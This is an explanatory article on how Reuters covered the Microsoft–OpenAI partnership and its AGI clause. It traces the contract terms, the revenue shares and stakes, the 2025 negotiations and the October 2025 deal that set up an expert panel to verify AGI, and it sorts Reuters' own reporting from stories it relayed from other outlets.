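# Reuters' reporting on the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership and its AGI clause

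## What the AGI clause said before the 2025 talks

The AGI clause was a set of terms in the contracts between Microsoft and OpenAI. Under these terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would change or end if OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which broadly means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The companies agreed the first version in 2019 and added a financial test in 2023. In October 2025 they agreed that an outside panel would verify any claim to AGI, and in April 2026 they dropped the AGI condition.

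Reuters treated the clause as a business story. Microsoft, one of the world's largest listed companies, had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI. GeekWire reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told a jury in May 2026 that the company had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", and that another Microsoft executive at the same trial put total spending on the partnership, including computing, at more than $100 billion. If OpenAI's nonprofit board declared that AGI had arrived, Microsoft could lose some of the rights it had paid for. Neither company published the contract, so for years shareholders had to judge the risk from a few lines on OpenAI's website and from news reports.

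In *Musk v. Altman*, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft, alleging that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders and its main partner. The trial exhibits and testimony disclosed several contract terms that the public had previously known only through unnamed sources.

### The 2019 bargain

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and soon needed more computing power than its donors would pay for. On July 22, 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, would become OpenAI's exclusive computing provider, and the two companies would develop AI supercomputers together. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, wrote in the announcement that building a product was the obvious way to cover costs but would change OpenAI's focus, so OpenAI would instead license "some of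 our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

That prefix meant Microsoft was buying into what OpenAI made on the way to AGI, but not AGI itself. OpenAI later stated this more bluntly on a web page about its structure, which Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI's board will decide when humanity has reached AGI* (2023) and CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* both quoted. According to the page, the nonprofit's board would determine when OpenAI had attained AGI, and such a system was "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". IP here is intellectual property, such as models and the products built on them. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9* (2026), a court report on Nadella's testimony, also reports that the initial agreements gave Microsoft no interest in OpenAI's technology after AGI.

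Microsoft seems to have accepted the AGI clause partly because AGI looked remote. Harry Shum, then head of its AI research, wrote in early 2018 that he had visited OpenAI a year before and seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI", according to emails that GeekWire found in the court filings. Microsoft was more immediately worried about Google. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, asked Microsoft's board to approve the investment. Scott warned in their memo that Google had pulled ahead and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results, GeekWire reported. Scott also wanted Azure to have a customer demanding enough to show Microsoft what infrastructure it had to build.

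Microsoft had no seat on the board that would decide about AGI, but it did hold a veto over other matters. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 listed "Major Decisions" that needed approval from investors holding a majority of the contributed money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. GeekWire's list of these decisions includes changes to OpenAI's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution, but not a declaration of AGI. The board could also act with little warning. When it fired Altman in November 2023, Microsoft's leaders found out 10 to 15 minutes before he did. Altman returned within days.

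### A cap on profits and a share of revenue

To take outside investment, OpenAI had set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control in March 2019. It capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected to set lower caps in later rounds. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) quotes draft terms that Altman sent to Musk in August 2018, in which OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". The AGI clause followed the same reasoning as the cap. Investors would get a large but finite reward, and the nonprofit would keep control of whatever came after.

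Hood told colleagues in July 2019 that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and doubted that it was constraining or altruistic, according to GeekWire.

The lawsuit revealed the ceilings on Microsoft's own returns. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an anonymous digest of the court record, lists them as $20 billion on the $1 billion Microsoft invested in 2019, $12 billion on a further $2 billion in 2021, and $60 billion on $10 billion in 2023. An anonymous digest is weak evidence by itself, but the three ceilings add up to $92 billion, a total that is much better supported. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) traced it to Microsoft planning documents from early 2023. Nadella confirmed it on the stand when Musk's lawyer produced a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board. GeekWire reported that, under a footnote in the memo,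 the amount would grow by 20% a year from 2025, which could roughly double it in four years.

Alongside the capped return, the companies shared revenue with each other. OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to reporting by The Information, a subscription technology news site, summarized in The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. OpenAI would owe this share even in a year of heavy losses. Microsoft also paid OpenAI a share, as shown by OpenAI's April 2026 announcement, *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, which said that Microsoft "will no longer pay a revenue share to OpenAI". That sentence gives no percentage.

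### From the Charter to $100 billion

In its April 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's mission was to ensure that such systems benefit all of humanity.

The 2019 contract used almost the same words. It became public in early May 2026 as an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*, and Lopatto and Field (2026), live-blogging the trial for The Verge, posted the key line about a week before closing arguments. The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the document is 36 pages long and defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Apart from grammar, the only difference is that the contract refers to one system instead of several.

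That line was open to legal dispute. "Most" work might mean most occupations, most hours or most wages. It is also unclear whether plumbing and nursing count, or whether the system has to beat the average worker or the best one. Brockman's 2019 announcement described AGI differently, as a system that masters a field to the level of a world expert and masters more fields than any one person. Software that excelled at chemistry, law and music might fit that description while leaving most paid work to people. The programmer Simon Willison, who traced the clause's public wording over the years, wrote that an agreement that depends on the arrival of AGI needs "something a little more concrete" (Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

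The 2023 agreement set a profit threshold for AGI. In December 2024 The Information reported, citing documents OpenAI had distributed to investors, that the companies would treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion.

The profit figure used to define AGI appears to be the sum of the caps on early investors' returns, with Microsoft's $92 billion making up most of it. Commentators found it odd to define intelligence by profit, but the caps help explain the choice. Once OpenAI's technology could earn enough to pay those investors their maximum returns, there was little reason for Microsoft to keep its special rights.

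### Who decided, and what Microsoft would lose

The Information later described the clause in more detail. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, the clause has two stages. In the first, OpenAI's board determines that the company has achieved AGI. No account mentions any need for Microsoft's consent.

Accounts differ on what Microsoft would lose if OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI's page excluded only the AGI system from Microsoft's licence, which would leave Microsoft licensed to use everything earlier. GeekWire wrote that Microsoft would lose future models, while Willison described its commercial rights as becoming "null and void". OpenAI's version has the best support, since it comes from one of the parties and fits the "pre-AGI" wording of 2019. It may differ little in practice from GeekWire's, because the models that followed a first AGI would presumably be AGI too.

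In the second stage, the board determines that OpenAI has reached what the 2023 agreement called "sufficient AGI", meaning AI capable of generating the investors' maximum profits, even if it has not yet earned them. Microsoft's exclusive rights end once the board makes this determination. But Microsoft must approve the method for making it, and can delay the determination for a long time by rejecting one way of forecasting profits after another.

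A source gave The Information a conflicting account, saying that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. This is hard to reconcile with the web page, or with the testimony that Microsoft gained rights to post-AGI technology only in the 2025 restructuring. The source may have meant a later side agreement, but the public evidence favours the view that AGI was excluded from Microsoft's rights.

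The Wall Street Journal also reported, again citing unnamed sources, that the contract barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030. Microsoft could still build less advanced models, and it did, including a cheaper family called Phi. But if OpenAI had declared AGI in 2027, for example, Microsoft would have had no claim to OpenAI's system and no right to build a rival for three years. Microsoft's wish to remove the clause became a central dispute in the 2025 talks.

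The evidence for these terms is uneven.

| Term | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AGI | The 2019 contract, as The Verge quoted it | Documented |
| OpenAI's board decides when AGI has arrived | OpenAI's former web page | Documented |
| AGI falls outside Microsoft's licence | The same web page; testimony in Piedmont Exedra's account | Documented |
| $92 billion return for Microsoft | Microsoft memo, which Nadella confirmed in court | Documented |
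| Microsoft pays OpenAI a revenue share | OpenAI's April 2026 announcement | Documented, without the rate |
| OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of revenue | The Information | Reported |
| Sufficient AGI, at about $100 billion | The Information, from investor documents | Reported |
| Microsoft approves the method | The Information | Reported |
| Microsoft may not build AGI until 2030 | The Wall Street Journal, from unnamed sources | Reported |

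Suppose OpenAI builds a system that outperforms people at most paid work, brings in $50 billion a year and costs $49 billion to run, leaving $1 billion in profit. The system would meet the definition of AGI in the Charter and the 2019 contract, since neither mentions profit. If the two-stage account is right, the board could declare AGI, and Microsoft would lose its claim to this system but keep its exclusive rights to earlier models.

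The same system would probably fail the test for sufficient AGI, because at $1 billion a year it would need a century to earn $100 billion. But the wording Willison quotes sets no deadline and depends on what the systems are able to earn. If OpenAI's engineers expected to halve the running costs, annual profit would rise to $25.5 billion and the system would reach $100 billion in about four years. Microsoft had a say in whether such a forecast counts, because that is a question of method.

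In The Information's first account, from December 2024, the companies recognize AGI only once the profit test is met, so Microsoft would lose nothing before then. The 2019 exhibit cannot show which account is right, because the companies added the profit test in their 2023 agreement.

### How Reuters handles such stories

Reuters' stories on the clause are mainly of two kinds. A relayed report passes on another outlet's story. Reuters names that outlet, usually in the headline or first sentence, and often adds that it could not immediately verify the account. Ten relayed reports of one article in The Information are still one piece of evidence. An own-sourced report, which Reuters may label "Exclusive", rests on interviews, documents or unnamed people who spoke to Reuters' own journalists. Reuters also rewrites stories through the day, from a one-line alert to a full article with company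 responses, and the websites that buy its reports do not always replace the version they first took. Copies of the same story can therefore differ, so the date and headline are worth checking. Reuters publishes opinion columns separately through Breakingviews, its financial commentary service. Commentary can help explain the bargain, but it can't replace reporting on the contract's wording. *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a Reuters piece reprinted by the Bangladeshi newspaper The Daily Star, covers the exchange of money and computing for access in a few lines.

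## The talks of 2025 as Reuters reported them

On June 25, 2025, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Microsoft wanted OpenAI to remove the AGI clause and that OpenAI had so far refused. Reuters explained that under the existing terms, Microsoft's access to AGI would be "void" once OpenAI achieved it.

Reuters sent out at least two versions of this story. In the early one, which ran in the Malaysian newspaper The Sun, Reuters wrote that the companies had not immediately responded to its questions. In the later version, *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports*, Nishant and Gomes quoted a joint statement that the companies had emailed to Reuters. The companies called the partnership "long-term" and "productive" and said that talks were continuing. They had used the same sentence about the talks in response to a Wall Street Journal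 report nine days earlier. They did not confirm or deny a dispute over the clause.

### OpenAI's own plan to drop the clause

Six months earlier, on December 6, 2024, Reuters had relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI itself was discussing removing the AGI clause so that Microsoft would keep investing after AGI. The newspaper cited people familiar with the matter and said OpenAI's board had not decided. The Reuters article, *OpenAI aims more investment by removing 'AGI' clause with Microsoft* (2024), also quoted OpenAI's website, where the company said that AGI was "explicitly carved out of all commercial and IP licensing agreements". Readers could therefore confirm that the clause existed without relying on the newspaper's sources. Verdict quoted a statement in which Bret Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's board, spoke only of the board's duty to the company's mission.

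The December and June reports can both be right, since OpenAI may have been willing to give up the clause but wanted something in return. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, a 2024 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, had already pointed out that the board's power to declare AGI could let OpenAI leave the contract or give it "leverage in renegotiations".

### Revenue and shares

OpenAI wanted to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company legally bound to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Investors would hold ordinary shares in the PBC instead of capped claims on profits. In early May 2025 OpenAI scaled back the plan so that its nonprofit parent would stay in control, but the financial terms were still unsettled.

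On May 6, *OpenAI plans to cut Microsoft revenue share after restructuring, The Information reports* (Meenaktshi, 2025) relayed figures from private documents. Microsoft was due to receive 20% of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, but OpenAI had told some investors that by then it would share only 10% with all its commercial partners, including Microsoft. By June, OpenAI was earning $10 billion a year, and halving the rate would save it $1 billion annually at that level of revenue. The documents are decent evidence of OpenAI's plans, but a projection for investors does not show that Microsoft had agreed. OpenAI told The Information that it looked forward to finalizing the details soon.

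On May 11, *OpenAI negotiates with Microsoft for new funding and future IPO, FT reports* (Abraham, 2025) relayed a Financial Times report that Microsoft had offered to accept a smaller stake in exchange for access to technology that OpenAI developed after 2030, when the contract was due to end. The companies were also revising the wider contract, which dated from 2019, to let OpenAI sell shares to the public one day.

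Reuters left out some of the Financial Times's (2025) explanation of why OpenAI was under pressure. The article, as reprinted in the Irish Times, quoted insiders who thought that failing to create the PBC could critically damage fundraising. Dorothy Lund, a law professor at Columbia, told the Financial Times that a mission-driven company in need of investors' money is "in a dangerous position".

### June: cloud computing and threats

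On June 10, 2025, Reuters broke its own story about the partnership, *Exclusive-OpenAI taps Google in unprecedented cloud deal despite AI rivalry, sources say*. Citing three unnamed sources, Kenrick Cai and Krystal Hu reported that OpenAI planned to rent computing power from Google, its main rival in search and chatbots, and that the two companies had finalized the deal in May. One source said OpenAI's lock-in with Microsoft had prevented them from signing earlier. Azure's exclusive arrangement to supply OpenAI's data centers had ended in January 2025.

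The end of that arrangement did not settle a separate question about where customers could use OpenAI's models. Microsoft still had exclusive rights to host them on its cloud. On June 16 Reuters relayed a report from The Information that OpenAI wanted to change this too. Reuters' *BRIEF-OpenAI Seeks New Financial Concessions From Microsoft, A Top Shareholder* (2025) lists three other demands:

- Microsoft would take a stake of roughly 33% in the restructured business and give up its rights to future profits.
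- Microsoft would receive a smaller share of revenue in the coming years.
- OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, would fall outside the contract that gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's intellectual property.

The 33% figure had weaker support than the brief suggests. In the original article, *OpenAI Seeks New Financial Concessions From Microsoft, a Top Shareholder*, Muppidi and Holmes attributed it to one person who had spoken to OpenAI executives. They also wrote that the talks were in their eighth month "with no end in sight".

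The same day, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour. In *OpenAI executives have discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior, WSJ reports*, Nishant and Gomes (2025) relayed the Journal's report that the effort could include a public campaign and a request for federal regulators to review the contract. They noted that Microsoft had given up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024 to ease antitrust concerns. Thurrott's *OpenAI May Raise the Antitrust Weapon Against its Partner Microsoft* quotes the Journal as saying that the executives saw the complaint as a "nuclear option". A separate Reuters alert, *BRIEF-OpenAI Has Discussed Accusing Microsoft Of Anticompetitive Behavior During Their Partnership* (2025), included the Journal's claim that Microsoft wanted a larger stake than OpenAI would give.

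Microsoft had a threat of its own. On June 18 Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that the company was prepared to drop the talks if the two sides could not agree on issues such as its stake. In the first version, Varghese wrote that Microsoft was ready to "walk away" and was considering "halting" discussions. In a longer version, *Microsoft prepared to abandon high-stakes talks with OpenAI, FT reports*, Varghese and Babu (2025) changed "halting" to the milder "pausing" and added that Microsoft would fall back on its existing contract until 2030.

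Neither version gives the range of stakes under discussion. *Microsoft considers ending talks with OpenAI over equity disagreement*, an account of the same newspaper report by the Pakistani business site Profit, puts it at 20% to 49%. At the $500 billion valuation OpenAI was seeking by September, those stakes would be worth $100 billion and $245 billion.

A week later, Altman played down the quarrel on a New York Times podcast. He said he had spoken to Nadella on June 23 about their future together, but acknowledged that "there are points of tension and we certainly have those", Reuters reported on June 25. The story about the AGI clause followed the same day.

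### Who could afford to wait

Reuters repeated in several of these stories that OpenAI could not become a PBC without Microsoft's approval. OpenAI also had a deadline, because SoftBank, the Japanese investment group leading a $40 billion funding round, had made part of its money conditional on OpenAI completing the restructuring by the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft reach an understanding over ongoing contract negotiations* puts the amount at risk at $10 billion, while Outlook Business' *Microsoft Talks Deeper Tech Collaboration as OpenAI Eyes Google, Oracle Backing* puts it at $20 billion. Reuters wrote only of "billions".

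Microsoft could keep using OpenAI's technology until 2030 under the old contract, so delays in the talks hurt OpenAI sooner. But the AGI clause made Microsoft's access less secure. According to Futurism, which drew on the Journal's reporting, OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI based on a coding agent that could outdo an advanced human programmer. Some Microsoft executives had never wanted the clause and considered it "arbitrary and unenforceable". OODA Loop quoted the Journal as saying that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, believed the company was close to being able to declare AGI, while Nadella, his counterpart at Microsoft, doubted that anyone could reach it.

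Declaring AGI would have been risky for OpenAI in mid-2025. Microsoft could have challenged the declaration in court and withheld its approval of OpenAI's conversion to a public benefit corporation while the SoftBank deadline approached. The clause was probably more useful to OpenAI as something to trade than to invoke.

By July the companies seemed to be making that trade. On July 29, *Microsoft in advanced talks for continued access to OpenAI tech, Bloomberg reports* (Sophia, 2025) relayed an account from two people familiar with the negotiations. They said the companies were discussing terms that would let Microsoft use OpenAI's latest models even after a declaration of AGI, and that an agreement might be weeks away. Bloomberg's own article, which the South China Morning Post reprinted, added that Microsoft was the biggest holdout among OpenAI's investors and that a dispute over the size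 of its stake had grown into a renegotiation of the whole relationship.

### The September memorandum

On September 11 the companies announced that they had signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding. In the three-sentence statement (OpenAI, 2025), they said they were still working on a definitive agreement and remained focused on "delivering the best AI tools for everyone". They did not mention AGI, shares, revenue or the restructuring.

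Hu and Nellis (2025), in *Microsoft, OpenAI reach non-binding deal to allow OpenAI to restructure*, wrote that the new terms would allow OpenAI to proceed with its restructuring. This was a reasonable reading, since Microsoft's approval had been the obstacle. Taylor wrote in a memo published that day that, under the planned structure, the nonprofit would receive a stake worth more than $100 billion, or about 20% of OpenAI at the valuation it was seeking.

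The fullest copy of the story is *Microsoft, OpenAI reach non-binding deal to allow OpenAI to restructure*, on the website of the Irish public broadcaster RTÉ. It reports that OpenAI wanted a more conventional structure and more cloud providers, and had already signed $300 billion of long-term contracts with Oracle. Microsoft wanted to keep its access if OpenAI declared that its models had reached humanlike intelligence. The companies had not disclosed Microsoft's stake or whether its access would remain exclusive, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware still had to approve the new structure.

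Other reporters learned little more that week. *OpenAI’s deal with Microsoft could pave the way for a potential IPO* (Nolan, 2025) reports that both companies referred Fortune to the joint statement when it asked for details. Microsoft's shares nevertheless rose 2.4% in after-hours trading.

The next day Reuters relayed another report from The Information, which said OpenAI expected to share about 8% of its revenue with partners by the end of the decade, down from 20%. The drop would let it keep more than $50 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI plans to cut revenue share of Microsoft, partners* says the original report did not make clear whether the $50 billion was annual or cumulative. A cumulative figure is much more plausible, because to save $50 billion in one year by paying 12 percentage points less, OpenAI would need revenue of about $417 billion, more than 40 times its annualized revenue in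 June 2025.

Reuters left out two details that The Information's sources gave, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft to hold a third of OpenAI*: Microsoft would receive one-third of the restructured company, and it would not get a board seat.

### Would AGI void Microsoft's access?

Reuters described the effect of the AGI clause in three ways in the summer of 2025. In June, it reported that AGI would void Microsoft's access to "such a technology". In July, it reported that Microsoft would lose "some rights" to OpenAI's advanced technology, and in September that AGI "would end the current partnership".

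If the two-stage account of the contract is right, the June summary is accurate for the first stage, the declaration of AGI, as long as "such a technology" means the AGI system itself. It leaves out the second stage, the finding of "sufficient AGI", and with it Microsoft's say over the method. It also makes AGI sound like an event that anyone could observe, when the contract required a decision by the board. The Information made the board's role clearer in the opening of its June article, which said Microsoft had access through 2030 unless OpenAI's board decided that the AI could outsmart humans. Reuters had used almost the same sentence about access becoming void in December 2024, so it may have reused its background material.

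Reuters' July phrase, "some rights", is vague but unlikely to be wrong. Its September wording is too broad, because OpenAI's page on its structure, which Fortune (2024) also quoted, left Microsoft's terms for pre-AGI technology in place.

### What Reuters found and what it relayed

| Date | Subject | Origin | Companies' response to Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 6, 2024 | OpenAI considers dropping the clause | Financial Times | No immediate response |
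| May 6, 2025 | Lower revenue share | The Information | Microsoft declined to comment; no immediate response from OpenAI |
| May 11 | Equity in exchange for access after 2030 | Financial Times | Microsoft declined to comment; no immediate response from OpenAI |
| June 10 | Google cloud deal | Three sources who spoke to Reuters | OpenAI, Google and Microsoft declined to comment |
| June 16 | 33% stake and other demands | The Information | None given |
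| June 16 | Possible antitrust complaint | The Wall Street Journal | No immediate response |
| June 18 | Microsoft ready to abandon talks | Financial Times | No immediate response |
| June 25 | Altman's call with Nadella | New York Times podcast | No immediate response |
| June 25 | Dispute over the clause | The Information | Joint statement, in the later version |
| July 29 | Access after AGI | Bloomberg | Microsoft declined to comment; no immediate response from OpenAI |
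| Sept 11 | Memorandum | Joint statement and Taylor's memo | Public statement |
| Sept 12 | Revenue share of about 8% | The Information | No immediate response |

Ten of these twelve stories relay another outlet's material, counting the two June 16 items on the antitrust complaint as one. The September 11 story is Reuters' own work but relies largely on public announcements. Only the Google story, which concerned computing supply, depended on confidential sources who spoke to Reuters. On the AGI clause, Reuters' own additions were the quotation from OpenAI's website and the emailed statement.

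The June 25 story may contain a further exception. Reuters wrote that "according to sources" the companies had failed to agree on the restructuring after months of negotiations, but did not make clear whether those sources had spoken to Reuters or another outlet.

The Financial Times, The Information, Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal each reported from their own sources that the future of the AGI clause was under negotiation. Some of the same people may have briefed more than one of these papers, and both companies had reasons to leak during a negotiation. The stake and revenue figures are less certain than the claim about the clause, since they mostly reflect what one side wanted at the time.

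## The October 2025 deal and the panel to verify AGI

On October 28, 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the definitive agreement they had promised in their September memorandum. OpenAI could still declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the claim. Microsoft would also lose less if the panel agreed, since it would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI.

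The public terms come from a joint post on OpenAI's website, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft (2025) attached the same text to a Form 8-K, the notice that US companies file with the securities regulator about major events. The post only summarizes the contract, so several questions about the deal depend on the wording of a single bullet point.

### Shares, control and computing

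Microsoft gave the approval OpenAI needed to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the new company through its power to appoint and remove directors. The Foundation received 26% of the shares, plus a warrant for more if the company hits certain milestones. Microsoft received about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion at OpenAI's $500 billion valuation. Employees and other investors hold the rest.

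During the talks, The Information had reported that Microsoft would get about a third of OpenAI. Microsoft's stake in the deal was 27%, but according to the joint post it was 32.5%, close to the reported third, before OpenAI's recent funding rounds diluted it.

The recapitalization also removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, as GeekWire noted in its trial coverage. This probably mattered for the AGI clause, because the $100 billion test for "sufficient AGI" no longer matched any amount owed to investors.

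Delaware's attorney general issued a "statement of no objection" to the plan. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune that his office would not oppose the plan in court and had secured concessions on safety, the use of charitable assets and keeping OpenAI in the state.

OpenAI committed to buying an additional $250 billion of Azure services. In return, as Reuters described it, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, under which OpenAI had to offer it new computing business before going to a rival. The companies gave no period for the purchases. In the Breakingviews column *OpenAI secures freedom to dilute its investors*, Kwok assumed five years, the length of OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle. That works out at $50 billion a year, or half the annual revenue analysts expected Azure to have by mid-2026. Kwok also wrote that Microsoft would no longer be OpenAI's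 exclusive cloud provider, but that exclusivity had ended in January 2025.

Microsoft kept API exclusivity, which required developers' programmatic access to OpenAI's models to run on Azure, but OpenAI could now serve US national security customers on any cloud. OpenAI could also develop products with other companies and release some models with downloadable weights. Microsoft's licence did not cover OpenAI's consumer hardware. OpenAI had bought io Products, the startup of former Apple designer Jony Ive, for $6.5 billion that year.

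Microsoft could "now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties". The word "now" implies that it could not do so before, which supports The Wall Street Journal's earlier report of a ban lasting until 2030. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes a narrower ban, on building AGI with OpenAI's research.

Under the deal, if Microsoft used OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, Microsoft's models would be "subject to compute thresholds" significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models. The companies did not give a number. Reporters disagreed about what this meant. Edwards (2025), in *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, wrote for Ars Technica that Microsoft's models must exceed the thresholds. Field (2025), in *OpenAI has an AGI problem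 — and Microsoft just made it worse*, wrote for The Verge that the thresholds were limits. Field's reading makes more sense, because OpenAI had good reason to stop Microsoft from overtaking it with OpenAI's own methods and no obvious reason to make Microsoft train bigger models.

### What a verified claim would change

Microsoft's exclusive licence and its API exclusivity would last "until Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)". The companies did not mention the panel in that sentence, but presumably meant AGI that the panel had verified.

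The revenue share would also end once the panel verified AGI, "though payments will be made over a longer period of time". This seems to mean that OpenAI would stop owing a share of new revenue, but could take longer to pay what it already owed. At the 20% rate that Reuters and others reported, OpenAI would then keep $20 billion more of each $100 billion it earned after verification.

Microsoft's access to research IP would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. The companies defined research IP as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems", and included models OpenAI intended only for research or internal use. They excluded model weights, model architecture, the code for running and fine-tuning models, and data center technology. Microsoft kept its rights to these.

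If the panel verified AGI in 2028, Microsoft could still put OpenAI's newest commercial model into its office software in 2029, but Amazon and Google might be selling the same model. Microsoft would have the model's weights and could run it, but could no longer ask how OpenAI had trained it. If OpenAI used its first AGI only in its own laboratory, Microsoft would apparently lose access to it when the panel verified AGI, and regain access only if OpenAI turned it into a product. Microsoft's rights to "models post-AGI" were therefore weaker than they sound. They were also subject to "appropriate safety guardrails", which the companies did not describe.

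Edwards reported that Microsoft's rights to weights, architecture and code would expire once the panel verified AGI or after 2030. That contradicts the joint post, in which those limits apply only to research IP.

| | Verified in 2028 | Declared but rejected | Never declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive licence and API exclusivity | End in 2028 | Continue, on the likeliest reading | Continue; the licence itself runs through 2032 |
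| Revenue share | Stops accruing in 2028; OpenAI may pay the balance later | Continues | Continues, with no published end date |
| Research IP | Ends in 2028 | Ends after 2030 | Ends after 2030 |
| Models and products | Through 2032 | Through 2032 | Through 2032 |
| Compute thresholds on Microsoft's use of OpenAI's IP | End when OpenAI declares AGI | Unclear | Continue |

If the panel rejected a claim of AGI, the partnership would stay much as it was. The compute thresholds may be an exception, because the companies tied them to AGI "being declared" rather than verified. Read literally, that wording would let Microsoft train models of any size with OpenAI's IP even if the panel rejected the declaration. The companies may not have intended this, but if they did, it would have given OpenAI a reason not to declare AGI too early. They also did not explain whether OpenAI could try again after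 a rejection, or how soon.

In the last column, OpenAI might have built AGI without disclosing it. Only OpenAI could start the verification process. Microsoft had little reason to want that power, since it would lose exclusivity and revenue if AGI were verified.

### What Reuters added

Most of Reuters' story on the deal came from the joint post and other public statements. The late version, *Microsoft, OpenAI reach deal removing fundraising constraints for ChatGPT maker* (Seetharaman, Nellis and Sophia, 2025), also includes two facts that the companies had left out. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI would keep sharing about 20% of its revenue with Microsoft "for years to come", and both companies declined to say when the revenue-share commitments would end.

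The Information had published the 20% rate months earlier, for the old agreement. Reuters now had the same rate for the new agreement from its own sources. A person with knowledge of the deal also gave CNBC that rate in April 2026, according to Quartz (2026). All of these sources were anonymous, but the figure is fairly reliable because three newsrooms reported it over a year.

If Reuters' sources were right, OpenAI got more time to pay but not the rate cut it had projected to shareholders. The Information reported in September that OpenAI had projected a cut to about 8%.

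Kwok estimated what the share was worth. Applying 20% to sales forecasts that The Information had published the month before, Kwok arrived at around $100 billion in payments by 2030. The column does not list the yearly forecasts, but it is easy to work back to their total:

$100 billion ÷ 0.20 = $500 billion in revenue

That would average $100 billion a year over five years, ten times OpenAI's annualized revenue in June 2025. The estimate also depends on the rate staying the same and on the panel not verifying AGI before 2031. At 8% throughout, Microsoft would receive $40 billion from the same revenue. The companies later capped the total, at $38 billion according to Reuters (2026), which cited The Information.

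### From "no plans" to "most likely path"

Reuters rewrote the story during the day, and its account of a possible public offering changed. RTÉ's copy, *Microsoft, OpenAI reach new deal valuing OpenAI at $500 billion*, does not mention an offering. It may be the earliest version, or RTÉ's editors may have trimmed it. A fuller early copy, BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft, OpenAI reach new deal valuing OpenAI at US$500 billion*, paraphrases an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company had "no plans to focus on" one.

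Altman then said in a livestream that an initial public offering was the most likely path for the company, given how much money it needed. Reuters moved this to the top of the late version and dropped the spokesperson's line. Both statements can be true, since a company may expect to go public one day without working on it now. But a reader who saw only the early version would have got nearly the opposite impression. Kwok's column still included the spokesperson's line in its background notes.

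The late version also explains why OpenAI needed the money. Altman said on the livestream that the company had taken on $1.4 trillion of obligations to help build about 30 gigawatts of data centers. That is nearly three times OpenAI's valuation at the time. Reuters also changed its figure for ChatGPT's weekly users from more than 700 million to about 800 million, and its figure for the rise in Microsoft's shares from 2.5% to 2%. It cut a comment from Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, that the deal settled who owned the technology.

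In the late version of its story, Reuters mistakenly wrote that the revenue share would end once the panel "declares AGI". Under the deal, OpenAI makes the declaration and the panel then checks it, as Reuters correctly reported elsewhere in the same story.

### "A well-educated human adult"

All three copies describe AGI as the point when AI systems can match "a well-educated human adult". Reuters did not attribute the phrase to the contract. It differs from the 2019 definition that The Verge later published, which required a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

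The contract set a higher bar in some ways. It required the system to outperform people, not just match them, at paid work and with little supervision. An AI model that could pass any university exam but lost track of a project after two days might well match an educated adult in Reuters' sense. It would still fail the contract's test, because most jobs involve tasks that take longer than an exam.

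By April 2026 Reuters was describing AGI differently. Reuters' *OpenAI breaks off Microsoft exclusivity to free up path for Amazon, Google* (2026) describes it as the point at which AI "matches or surpasses human ability". This description no longer mentions an educated adult, and it does not specify which abilities, or whose. Kwok had called AGI "industry jargon for human-level reasoning", and a Reuters commentary in The Daily Star limited it to "intellectual tasks", although it then quoted OpenAI's own definition.

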